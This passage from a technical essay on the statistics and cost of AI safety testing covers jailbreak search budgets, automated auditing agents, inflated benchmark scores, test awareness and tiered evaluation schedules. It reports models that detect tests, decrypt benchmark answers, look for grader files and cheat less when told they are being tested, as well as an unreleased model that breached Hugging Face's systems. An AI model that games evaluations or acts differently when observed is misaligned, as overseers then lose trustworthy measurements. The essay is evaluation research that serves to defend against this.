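The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but adaptive attempts are not. An attacker may improve by learning from each reply, or may keep refining a bad idea without improving. A tester can measure how the success rate grows directly by running many separate searches up to the full budget and recording when each one first succeeds. OpenAI reports a similar curve for GPT-6 Astra's resistance to adaptive attackers. At a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. In a separate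 Gray Swan benchmark of 1,810 prompt-injection attacks, the estimated attack success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither figure is comparable with the one for Opus 4.5, which came from a different test with different budgets.

### Many cheap attempts or a few expensive ones

A tester who uses a model to write the attempts also has to choose which model. If the aim is a single success and successes are rare, the tester can compare models by their chance of success per dollar. A model that costs ten times as much per attempt is worth using only if its attempts succeed more than ten times as often.

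Jones and colleagues studied a harder version of this choice, in which the aim was to find the prompt with the highest failure probability. They compared prompts written by Claude 3.5 Haiku and the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and assumed that Sonnet's prompts cost 10 to 100 times as much. They took 100 to 1,000 prompts from each model and used their tail-forecasting method to predict which model would produce the worst prompt for a fixed budget, equivalent to 10,000 to 90,000 Haiku prompts.

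The forecasts were right about which writer was better in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always picking the writer that won more often. They were right 79% of the time when the failure probabilities of the two worst prompts differed by a factor of more than 100. In one example, Sonnet's prompts were more dangerous and their risk grew faster with the number of prompts, but the forecast correctly favoured buying ten times as many prompts from Haiku.

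This is a modest improvement overall, although many of the wrong choices made little difference because the two writers would have done about equally well. The sample used for the forecast also costs money. With a tenfold price difference, 1,000 prompts from each writer cost as much as 11,000 Haiku prompts, over a fifth of a 50,000-prompt budget. Jones and colleagues found that their forecasts overestimated more the further they extended, which probably favours the cheaper writer, whose forecast has to cover more prompts.

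The writers in this experiment never saw the target's replies. A more capable model might have a larger advantage when it can revise its attempts, so the result is a poor guide to choosing a model for adaptive red-teaming.

### How many hours experts need

Another way to measure search effort is the time a skilled person needs to find a failure. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives these times for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests. AISI's testers found one in every system they tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

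The time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart. At the $150 an hour assumed earlier for expert work, the cost rose from $25 to over $1,050. A red team with a one-hour limit would have found a universal jailbreak for the first model but probably reported none for the second.

Each time comes from a single evaluation, so the 40-fold ratio is uncertain. If search times vary as much as the waiting time for a random event, the times for two equally well-defended models would differ by a factor of at least 40 in about 5% of comparisons. But the testers broke the first model with a publicly known weakness and had to develop a new attack for the second, which makes it more likely that the defenses really improved.

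The hours needed to break a model's safeguards for one kind of request are a poor guide to the hours needed for another. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, put the effort at 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models with published weights were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. AISI attributes such differences mainly to how much work developers put into their defences. It found almost no relationship across models between general ability and resistance to attack, so a tester can't assume that a more capable model needs a smaller search.

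Later tests of GPT-5.6 show that a very large automated search can still miss what experts find. Before releasing the model in July 2026, OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours to search for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to running one A100 graphics processor for about 80 years. The best attack from this search succeeded on 10% of tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark with the safeguards active, and on none after OpenAI strengthened them. Four private red-teaming organisations also tested the safeguards for more than a month.

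AISI nevertheless found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its own testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the attacks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. Its testers had advantages a real attacker would lack, including the exact wording of the safety policy and immediate feedback from the safeguards, so the results do not show how long an outsider would need, or how much of the difference came from human skill rather than access.

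Counting expert hours also leaves out the experts' earlier experience. OpenAI notes that its private red-teamers build up knowledge over several releases, so an hour of their time is worth more than a newcomer's. AISI likewise expects a novice would have taken far longer than 7 hours.

### What an automated search costs

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, measures search effort in dollars. FAR.AI used an automated toolkit to run several hundred thousand prompts against four models, and counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. The estimated cost of finding one that worked in every area tested was $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal attack against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its toolkit would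 cost more than $14,000.

At $150 an hour, $14,000 pays for about 93 hours of expert work. AISI often needed only hours to break GPT-5.6's safeguards, though it had privileged access. The $14,000 is therefore the price of one search method rather than the lowest price of breaking a model. FAR.AI calls its leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". Its headline prices assume a low-effort attacker, and for some models, an expert's adjustments led to about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

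An unsuccessful search also shows only that the average cost of a success is more than about a third of the amount spent. This follows from the rule of three, with 95% confidence, if successes arrive at a steady average rate. Spending $14,000 without a success therefore supports an average cost above about $4,700. To establish an average above $14,000, a tester would have to spend about $42,000 and find nothing.

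### Automated auditing agents

Automated auditing agents apply the same loop to misbehaviour that may appear only in a long conversation. Anthropic released two such open-source tools, Petri and Bloom, in late 2025. In both, one model creates a situation and interacts with the target, often playing the user and simulating tool results, and another model grades the conversation. Petri starts from short instructions for many different situations, which suits it to a broad search. Bloom starts from a description of one behaviour and generates many scenarios to measure how often that behaviour occurs.

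The cost of a run depends on the models and the length of the conversation. Suppose the auditor and the target each write 500 tokens in each of 30 turns, and every model costs as much as GPT-6.2 Astra. The two models write 30,000 tokens, which cost $1.20. Each also rereads the growing conversation at every turn, for a total of about 870,000 input tokens. The whole run, including grading, costs about $2 if most of these input tokens are billed at the cached price, and more than $8 without caching.

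$1,000 buys 500 audits at $2 each, or a little under 7 hours of expert time. The audits can cover many more situations, and they can reveal behaviour that a single question would not, such as an agent hiding an earlier mistake from its user. The expert is more likely to invent a kind of attack that the auditor's instructions do not suggest. If none of the 500 audits finds a failure, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 0.6%, but only for situations like those the auditor creates.

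An auditing agent can also miss failures when its simulation is unconvincing. If an invented file or tool result contradicts something earlier in the conversation, the target may recognise the test and behave better than it otherwise would. When the auditor, the grader and the target come from the same developer, they may share blind spots. Reading a sample of unflagged conversations as well as flagged ones helps detect both problems.

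Violation rates also depend on whether they are measured per message or per conversation. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with simulated users in long conversations about mental health, and reported the share of the model's messages that complied with its policies. If each message had an independent 1% chance of breaking a policy, about 18% of conversations with 20 replies would contain at least one violation. A developer who compares a per-message rate with a per-conversation rate could therefore misjudge the risk by a large factor.

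### Failures that no user would meet

A common objection to deep red-teaming is that, with enough attempts, a tester can make almost any model fail in ways that would never happen in ordinary use. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that optimising for a behaviour can find cases too rare to matter in practice. The search can also miss real failures if it covers the wrong kinds of input or gets stuck.

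The objection is right about accidental failures. In OpenAI's simulation of ordinary ChatGPT use, about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol broke the harassment policy. A developer who wants to know how often users will see such replies learns much more from this rate than from a prompt an automated search found after 10,000 attempts.

The difficulty of finding a failure is much weaker reassurance against deliberate misuse, because attackers search too, and their attempts add up. Suppose a jailbreak takes 10,000 attempts to find on average. Someone who makes 20 attempts has only a 0.2% chance of finding it, but 5,000 such people would find it about ten times between them. If one of them publishes it, everyone else needs only one attempt.

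A company that hosts its own model can limit how many attempts an attacker gets. OpenAI says it may review, restrict or ban accounts that repeatedly try to get dangerous help, so a test with unlimited attempts may overstate what a single attacker could do. The limit is less effective against people who spread their attempts over many accounts.

How much a finding matters depends on the harm it could cause and on whether anyone would make the effort to repeat it. A universal jailbreak for biological misuse that takes an expert 7 hours deserves a response, while a rude reply that takes 10,000 attempts probably does not. With prompt injection, an attacker can do a long search beforehand, and ordinary users can then encounter the result just by asking an agent to read a web page that contains the attack.

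## How small and fixed test suites are gamed

A developer who runs the same suite on every checkpoint uses the scores to make decisions, such as which version to release, which system prompt to keep and which failures to train away. Each decision favours whatever does well on those particular items, so over time the model can come to behave better on them than on other inputs.

Some developers game test suites deliberately, by training on a benchmark's answers or by testing dozens of versions of a model and publishing only the best score. But an honest developer who picks the top scorer from many versions gets the same inflated score, test items can get into training data by accident, and models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Outsiders can rarely tell whether the distortion was deliberate, but they can often estimate its size.

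### Picking the best of many variants

Suppose a developer tests M equally safe versions of a model on n items each. Their scores differ by chance, and the highest one overstates the true pass rate p by about

**inflation = e(M) × √(p(1 − p)/n) × √(1 − ρ)**

Here e(M) is the average maximum of M random draws from a standard bell curve, which is 0.56 for two draws and 2.0 for 27. The correlation between the versions' sampling errors is ρ. If p is 90% and ρ is zero, the inflation in percentage points is:

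| Versions tested | 100 items | 1,000 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 27 | 6.0 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 2.4 | 0.8 |

The bell curve is only an approximation. Scores near 90% have little room to rise before they reach 100%. With 100 items and 27 versions, an exact calculation gives 5.5 points, which is still enough to make a model that fails 10% of the time appear to fail 4.5% of the time.

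Versions tested on the same items tend to fail the same ones, which raises ρ. If ρ is 0.75, the inflation halves. Real differences between versions can also account for part of the best version's lead. If the true pass rates vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of 27 versions scores about 6.7 points above average on 100 items, and about 1.3 of those points are real.

A clean result is even less reliable when a developer can select among several versions of a model. A version with a 3% failure rate has about a 5% chance of passing 100 items without a failure. If the developer tests 27 such versions on separate sets of 100 items, the chance that at least one passes without a failure is 73%. Reducing that chance to 5% would take a little over 200 items per version.

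Public leaderboards select in the same way among models from many developers. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the resulting inflation by drawing m tasks at random, with replacement, from a benchmark's N tasks and ranking the models again on each draw. Their correction for the top position is

**adjustment = √(m/N) × average of (winner's score in the draw − the same model's score on all N tasks)**

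The square root scales the chance variation in a small sample down to the level expected for the full benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, two of 173 models tied for first place with 79.2%, and the estimated inflation was 0.9 points. The record score rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

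To check the correction method, Xu and colleagues picked winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error for the top position from 2.38 points to 0.73. The inflation comes from sampling noise, so it affects private benchmarks too.

Software that improves prompts automatically has the same weakness. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) tested MIPROv2, which tries many instructions for a model and keeps those that score best on a validation set. On one task, the measured improvement was 5.5 points too high with a small validation set and 0.7 points too high with a larger one. The program also chose worse instructions with the small set, for a real gain of 5.8 points instead of 11.4. When the set had only 16 items, six to nine candidates tied for the best score and the program kept the first. A developer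 who tunes a system prompt against a few safety scenarios should expect similar problems.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

The best-known dispute about this kind of selection concerns Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by having users choose between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some companies could test several versions privately and publish a score only for the one they released. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google.

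How much this helped is less clear. The paper simulated a developer picking the best of many versions, and it reports a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the result depends entirely on how much the simulated versions vary, and that the researchers chose this amount arbitrarily. LMArena puts the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. On the Elo scale, an 11-point lead corresponds to winning about 51.6% of votes.

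These estimates measure different things. *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical note, describes a simulation of identical versions, where the winner's advantage is pure luck. The simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* also includes real differences between versions. LMArena considers helping developers find their best model part of a benchmark's purpose. That is reasonable if the version that wins the most votes is also better in other respects, but a version could also win because it suits the Arena's voters.

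Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so LMArena is right that the gap is within noise. A developer who can choose which score to publish still benefits from that noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them.

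LMArena rightly replies that new votes keep arriving after a release and soon correct a lucky score. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would label the scores provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. A fixed safety suite gets no new votes to correct a lucky score, and with 100 items instead of 3,000 votes, its sampling noise is roughly five times as large.

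Neither argument deals with unpublished scores. The programmer Simon Willison criticised LMArena's first response for not addressing them, since they would show how well a company is doing at building models. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every result and limiting how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three. For a safety test, publishing even just the number of versions tested would let readers estimate how inflated the published score is.

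### Training towards the test

A model can also score too well because its training data included the test or something very close to it. This problem, known as contamination, often happens without the developer intending it. People discuss test items in papers, blog posts and software repositories, and developers collect much of their training data from the web.

An agent that can search the web may find the answers during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes this problem on BrowseComp, which tests whether models can find obscure information online. In some cases, the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. Encrypting the answers is therefore weak protection when the model can write and run code.

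Training on material similar to a test can raise a model's score as much as seeing the answers. Singh and colleagues trained a model with different shares of Chatbot Arena data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of prompts chosen to resemble the Arena's. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and is judged by a model, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much in the live Arena. Most safety suites also have fixed prompts and are graded by a model, so the experiment may be more relevant to them than to the Arena.

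Ordinary safety training can inflate a model's score on a fixed test suite. Suppose a model fails ten prompts in a suite of 100, and the developer adds those ten to the training data. The next checkpoint may then pass all 100, even if it learned to refuse only those ten requests and still fails about 10% of other prompts. If it learned something more general, its failure rate on other prompts is lower, but its score on the suite is the same.

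Direct evidence that models pass well-known prompts but fail fresh ones is harder to find for safety tests than for capability tests. Angell and colleagues' rewording experiment doesn't clearly provide it, because they used the riskiest of many rewordings for each request. That choice would raise the failure count even for a model that had never seen the benchmark.

A fairer test would compare the published prompts with new ones that nobody had selected for difficulty. If the model fails 2% of the published prompts and 5% of the new ones, the tester would need about 590 of each to detect the difference, according to the sample-size formula for two failure rates. The runs would cost under $60 at 4.9 cents each. Writing the 590 new prompts would cost almost $15,000 if an expert paid $150 an hour spends ten minutes on each. The tester should also run both sets on a model trained before the benchmark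 was published, because the new prompts may be harder.

### Recognising a test

Even an entirely new suite can give a misleading score if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Evaluators first need to find out how recognisable the tests are. In their June 2026 study, Williams and colleagues collected runs by GPT-5.2 from real ChatGPT traffic, replayed conversations and conventional tests. They showed each run to a separate copy of the model and asked whether the run came from a test. They also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for "metagaming", meaning thoughts about how someone was overseeing or grading it, and for statements that it was in an alignment test.

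| Source of the runs | Labelled as a test | Metagaming | Mentioned an alignment test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.4% | 0.12% | 0.018% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.076% | 0.007% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 61.9% | 26.8% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 76.0% | 1.2% |
| SWE-Bench (public coding tasks) | 100% | 29.1% | 0% |
| AIME (public maths problems) | 99.9% | 1.5% | 0% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 98.9% | 0.84% | 0% |
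| MonorepoBench (private coding tasks) | 99.5% | 16.9% | 0% |

The detector recognised the private tests almost as easily as the public ones, so it did not need to have seen the items before. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious clues, such as an exam-style question or a request to create a file called solution.py.

The table also shows that recognising a test need not lead to acting on that recognition. The detector labelled nearly every maths run as a test, but GPT-5.2 rarely thought about oversight while solving the problems. A model can do little with a maths problem except solve it, whereas a model that suspects it is being tested for scheming can choose to behave well.

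The detector wrongly flagged 5.4% of real conversations as tests, so such a strategy would also be imprecise. If one conversation in 1,000 were a test, fewer than one in 50 of the flagged conversations would be tests. A model that behaved better in the conversations the detector flagged would do so in about 5% of real ones. This offers only limited reassurance, because many of the false alarms were school assignments or users trying out the model's abilities, and those may seldom involve anything dangerous.

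Signs of test awareness have become more common. In a 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research put the rate at 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Some models searched for files such as "grader.py" during tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that test awareness in Chinese models rose from near zero to almost the level of their American rivals within a few months.

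Models can learn to reason about the test situation without anyone deliberately training them to. OpenAI found that this reasoning increased in o3 and later models during reinforcement learning meant to improve their capabilities. A plausible explanation is that working out what a grader rewards often earns a higher score in training, and the habit carries over to safety tests.

AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Decoder, describes OpenAI's December 2026 account of how newer models can often detect tests and may then adapt their answers to what the testers seem to expect. Inconsistent data or tool responses can reveal the test. OpenAI therefore adds other checks to its static tests, including monitoring during training and internal use, and agents that search for misbehaviour.

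### Behaving differently because of it

Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 tried to measure whether the model's awareness of being tested affected what it did. An investigator with access to the model's internal signals looked for a belief that the situation was a test, and a grader scored from 1 to 10 how clearly this belief had shaped a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or higher, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether those choices made the model look safer, or by how much.

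Researchers can check whether a model behaves better because it believes it is being tested by changing that belief and running the test again. Hobbhahn describes an experiment from the safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which Anthropic suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content. The model mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved more. This is good evidence that awareness improved its test results, although suppressing a feature for "suspicious content" might also make a model less wary of harmful requests in general.

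In a simpler experiment, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added one line to the prompt saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%. The rate for Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

The result comes from one task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary coding task with a flawed scoring rule, and peralice found that it seemed to exploit weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 did. Fable 5.2's near-zero cheating rate on most of peralice's other tasks that tempt models to cheat could therefore reflect skill at spotting such tasks more than greater honesty.

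Awareness of being tested does not always make a model look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared OpenAI's agent safety tests with similar situations in real use, such as an agent meeting a warning or a restriction during a long task. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the wrong purpose for the test. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right or the wrong purpose shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

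This fits peralice's result better than it might seem to. The added line stated that the benchmark measured agent behaviour, which gave Fable 5.2 a strong hint that it was being tested and for what purpose. The inferred aims of the testers may affect a model's behaviour more than whether it recognises the test.

More runs cannot fix this problem. If a model fails 7% of the time in a test and 34% of the time in real use, a million test runs will only measure the 7% very precisely. But it is often affordable to compare versions of a test with and without a clue. Detecting a difference as large as 34% versus 7% with 80% power takes only about 31 runs of each version, or $620 in total at $10 a run. Small differences between low failure rates are still expensive to detect.

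### Why reuse did little harm to ImageNet and Kaggle

Researchers worried about repeated use of test sets long before language models, but their studies were mostly reassuring. In 2019, one group published results from new test sets it had built for vision benchmarks such as ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reports that models scored noticeably lower on the new photographs, but that improvements on the old test set mostly carried over to the new one. This suggests that years of tuning against the old photographs did not cause most of the drop. Another 2019 study of more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, a website where teams compete to make the best predictions, found little evidence of severe overfitting.

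One explanation, which *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) notes, is that models trained for the same benchmark often make very similar predictions, which leaves little noise to exploit. In the formula for best-of-many selection, this corresponds to ρ close to 1. Another is that tests with many possible answers are harder to overfit. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) discusses a third explanation, that researchers respond mainly to clear improvements over the previous best and ignore small differences.

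Small safety suites differ from ImageNet most obviously in size, and the difference is important. ImageNet's standard validation set has 50,000 images. If 27 models each had a true accuracy of 75% and unrelated errors, the best score would be about 0.4 points above the true accuracy, compared with 5.5 points for the models tested on 100 safety items. Safety tests also usually have only two outcomes, pass or fail, while ImageNet has 1,000 categories.

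Another difference is how people use the scores. The ImageNet results are reassuring about comparisons between models, but absolute scores dropped on new photographs. A developer deciding whether a failure rate is below 1% needs the absolute number to be accurate.

According to Allouah and Duchi, when a suite gives one overall score, the number of test items needed to track the best of k submissions grows with the logarithm of k. If the suite scores models on enough separate criteria, and users can weight them as they like, the number grows with the square root of k. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles the logarithm but multiplies the square root by ten. The growth is faster because many more submissions can be the best under some weighting, and each one reveals something about the hidden items.

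They tested this with deliberate attacks on four language-model benchmarks. The attacker submitted thousands of programs that randomly assigned each prompt to one of two models, then used the feedback to combine them into a final entry. That entry was a false winner if it ranked first on the reused items but not on fresh ones. This happened in an average of 49% of trials when the leaderboard revealed only new records in the overall score, and in 95% when it showed all the scores of any entry that no earlier one had beaten on every criterion.

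The attacks used 2,048 to 32,768 submissions, far more than most developers would make by hand. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development. But a safety suite that reports results for 20 categories at every checkpoint gives the developer this richer feedback, and an automated system that adjusts training or prompts could make thousands of submissions without anyone intending an attack.

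### Defences and what they cost

The cheapest protection against best-of-many selection is to retest the winner on new items. A developer could screen 27 versions on 100 items each, then run the best one on 1,000 new items. At 4.9 cents a run, all 3,700 runs cost about $180. The second score is unbiased, and its standard error at a 90% pass rate is just under one point. The developer has to report this score even if it is disappointing, because testing the runner-up instead would start the selection again.

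Hiding the items prevents direct training on them, but a model can still come out on top by luck, and the models in Williams and colleagues' study recognised private tests anyway. The items may also not stay hidden, because a developer that hosts its own model receives the prompts an outside tester sends to it. Singh and colleagues point out that companies can collect every Arena prompt sent to their models. An outside tester must therefore either get the developer to promise not to keep the prompts or treat each item as public after its first use. Hiding the items also makes it harder for others to spot mislabelled or badly written questions.

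Rotation replaces some of the items at regular intervals, which limits how long a developer can tune against any of them. It also raises writing costs because each item is used fewer times. The agent task in the earlier example costs $200 to write. Retiring it after five occasions instead of 50 raises the writing cost from $4 to $40 per occasion, and the best number of repeats from about one to about three. Rotation therefore favours fewer items with more repeats.

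Age alone is a poor guide to when an item set needs replacing. A study cited by Ulurmak and Kurban examined 60 benchmarks and found that 54.5% of those more than five years old no longer separated the top models well, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old. A better signal is a growing gap between scores on the old items and scores on a small batch of new ones.

Having a model write new items for every test is much cheaper than paying people to write them. At GPT-6.2 Astra's output price, 1,000 prompts of 500 tokens each cost about $20 to write, and an expert could check 100 of them in under four hours for $500. But prompts from one generator tend to resemble each other, so 1,000 of them may provide only as much information as a far smaller number of independent prompts. A new set may also be easier or harder than the last, so the developer has to run both checkpoints on it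 to compare them fairly, which adds about $49 for 1,000 short prompts and $10,000 for 1,000 agent runs.

Another approach keeps the same test items but reveals less about the scores. The Ladder, which Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed in 2015, publishes a new score only when it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. A developer therefore learns nothing from small random differences.

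A useful margin is hard to find on a small suite. With 100 items and a true pass rate of 90%, a margin of 2 points would let many lucky scores through. A margin of 6 points would block most of them but would also hide an improvement from 90% to 95%, which halves the failure rate. With 10,000 items, a margin of 1 point would be enough. The Ladder also reports only improvements, but a safety tester urgently needs to know when a new checkpoint is worse.

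Reusable-holdout methods, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced the same year, use one open set of items and one hidden set. If the scores on the two sets differ by less than a threshold, the developer gets the open set's score. Otherwise, the developer gets the hidden set's score with random noise added. This warns the developer about overfitting while revealing little about the hidden items. But the noise and the threshold again have to be small compared with the differences that matter, which requires a large hidden set.

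All methods that limit feedback conflict with the other purpose of safety testing, which is to show developers what to fix. A developer who sees only a rounded score cannot read the failing transcripts. The practical solution is to keep two pools of test items, an open one whose failures the developer can study and train on, and a sealed one that produces only a score. When the developer needs to investigate a failure from the sealed pool, that item moves to the open pool and a new item replaces it.

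None of this makes a test harder to recognise. Replaying real conversations does, as the table of detection rates shows, but it mostly covers ordinary requests. For agents, testers can remove clues such as file names and check that simulated tools give consistent answers. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, suggests removing information about specific tests and oversight methods from the training data of potentially dangerous models. So far, the proposal rests mainly on conceptual arguments. Filtering might prevent a model from identifying a particular benchmark, but it would not remove exam questions from the web. GPT-5.2 recognised most tests from their format. Hobbhahn also warns that attempts to reduce awareness may only make it less visible, so the score would still be distorted but the tester would no longer see the warning signs.

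## Schedules that combine cheap and deep tests

A tiered schedule combines cheap and deep tests, and reserves most of the money for the versions that seem most likely to have a serious failure:

1. Run a screening test on every checkpoint, such as a few hundred agent tasks or tens of thousands of short prompts with automated grading.
2. Run a deep evaluation when a trigger fires, for example when the failure rate passes a set alarm level.
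3. Before a release, run the full round of tests on the version that users will get, even if no trigger has fired.
4. After release, keep grading a sample of real conversations and agent runs.

Sampling after release is cheap because the replies already exist. At the earlier price of half a cent per short reply, grading 30,000 replies costs $150, and a sample that size has a 95% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10,000 replies. But if the grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, checking those roughly 300 flags takes a person ten hours and costs $1,500. Sampling can reveal failures in uses that nobody tested, but only after users have encountered them. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot sample replies from copies that run elsewhere.

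The same design can work within a single run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more expensive automated investigators. The most serious alerts go to staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the runs it monitors.

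### What can trigger a deep evaluation

| Trigger | When it fires | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The screening result passes the alarm level | Failures for which the screen has no items, and skills it underestimates |
| Training compute | The computing spent on training has grown by a set factor | Gains from better data, training methods or agent software |
| Elapsed time | A set number of months has passed | A sudden jump between two dates |
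| New tools or access | The model gets a browser, a larger token budget or a new group of users | Changes in the model itself |

Training compute was once the standard trigger for new tests. The first safety frameworks called for them whenever "effective compute", which also counts improvements in algorithms, had grown by a set factor: two at OpenAI, four at Anthropic and six at Google DeepMind. Compute has since become a poorer guide to when tests are needed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) notes that advances in reasoning can bring new capabilities with less training than before.

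A score trigger worked as intended in August 2026. After a few days of internal tests on Astra, then unreleased, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability, at which its framework requires safeguards even during development. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools and ran further evaluations. *Path to Astra*, published 25 days after the announcement, confirmed the Critical rating.

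Another trigger failed that summer, when a different unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated the model's abilities. A trigger based on expected ability is least reliable when a model is more capable than expected.

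OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. A developer can easily check whether a run uses tools, but deciding whether a model is as capable as Sol still takes judgement. A developer that wanted to avoid the same mistake could monitor every run with tools, whatever the model's capability.

Each trigger misses some problems, so it is safer to run the deep evaluation when any one of them fires. This causes more false alarms. If four independent triggers each fire needlessly on 5% of checkpoints, at least one will do so on about 19%.

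### A year of 50 checkpoints

Suppose a developer produces 50 checkpoints in a year, and two of them have a serious failure. A screening test costs $2,000, catches 80% of such failures and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound checkpoints. A deep evaluation costs $200,000 and catches 95%. If the developer runs the deep evaluation only after an alarm, the expected cost is

**50 × $2,000 + (2 × 0.8 + 48 × 0.1) × $200,000 = $1.38 million**

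On average, the schedule runs 6.4 deep evaluations. It catches a failure only if both the cheap and deep tests detect it, so it catches 0.8 × 0.95, or 76%, of failures. Running the deep evaluation on all 50 checkpoints catches 95% of failures and costs $10 million.

Spending the extra $8.6 million finds an average of 0.38 more failures, at about $23 million each. That might be worth paying to find a failure that could help someone make a biological weapon, but probably not one that produces rude replies. Even if the money is justified, 50 deep evaluations may take too long. If each one takes two weeks, 50 require 100 weeks of testing, compared with about 13 weeks for 6.4.

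Before any testing, a checkpoint has a 4% chance of a serious failure. That chance rises to 25% if the checkpoint sets off the screen's alarm and falls to 0.9% if it passes. Because three in four alarms are false, staff may start to take them less seriously.

The number of alarms also varies from year to year, exceeding six in about 46% of years and ten in about 4%. A developer who has budgeted for six deep evaluations will therefore often be tempted to raise the alarm level late in the year. Budgeting for ten would cost $2.1 million and mostly avoid this.

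### Lowering the alarm level

Lowering the alarm threshold catches more failures but causes more false alarms. The number of extra false alarms depends on how well the screen separates faulty checkpoints from sound ones. The table assumes that the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

| Failures the screen catches | False alarms | Deep evaluations a year | Total cost | Failures caught by both tests |
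|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 6.4 | $1.4 million | 76% |
| 90% | 20% | 11.4 | $2.4 million | 86% |
| 95% | 32% | 17.1 | $3.5 million | 90% |
| 99% | 58% | 29.8 | $6.1 million | 94% |

Moving from the first row to the second costs about $5 million per additional failure found. Moving from the third to the fourth costs about $34 million per additional failure, because most of the extra alarms come from sound checkpoints. On these assumptions, a developer could get most of the benefit of deep-testing everything for $3.5 million, about a third of the price.

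The alarm level in a small screen may already be as low as it can go. At $10 per agent run, $2,000 pays for 200 runs, and the most sensitive setting raises the alarm after a single failure. At that setting, a checkpoint that fails 1% of the time has a 13% chance of passing all 200 runs. A checkpoint with an acceptable failure rate of 0.2% has a 33% chance of setting off the alarm. Reducing both chances requires more runs.

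### Deep evaluations that need no alarm

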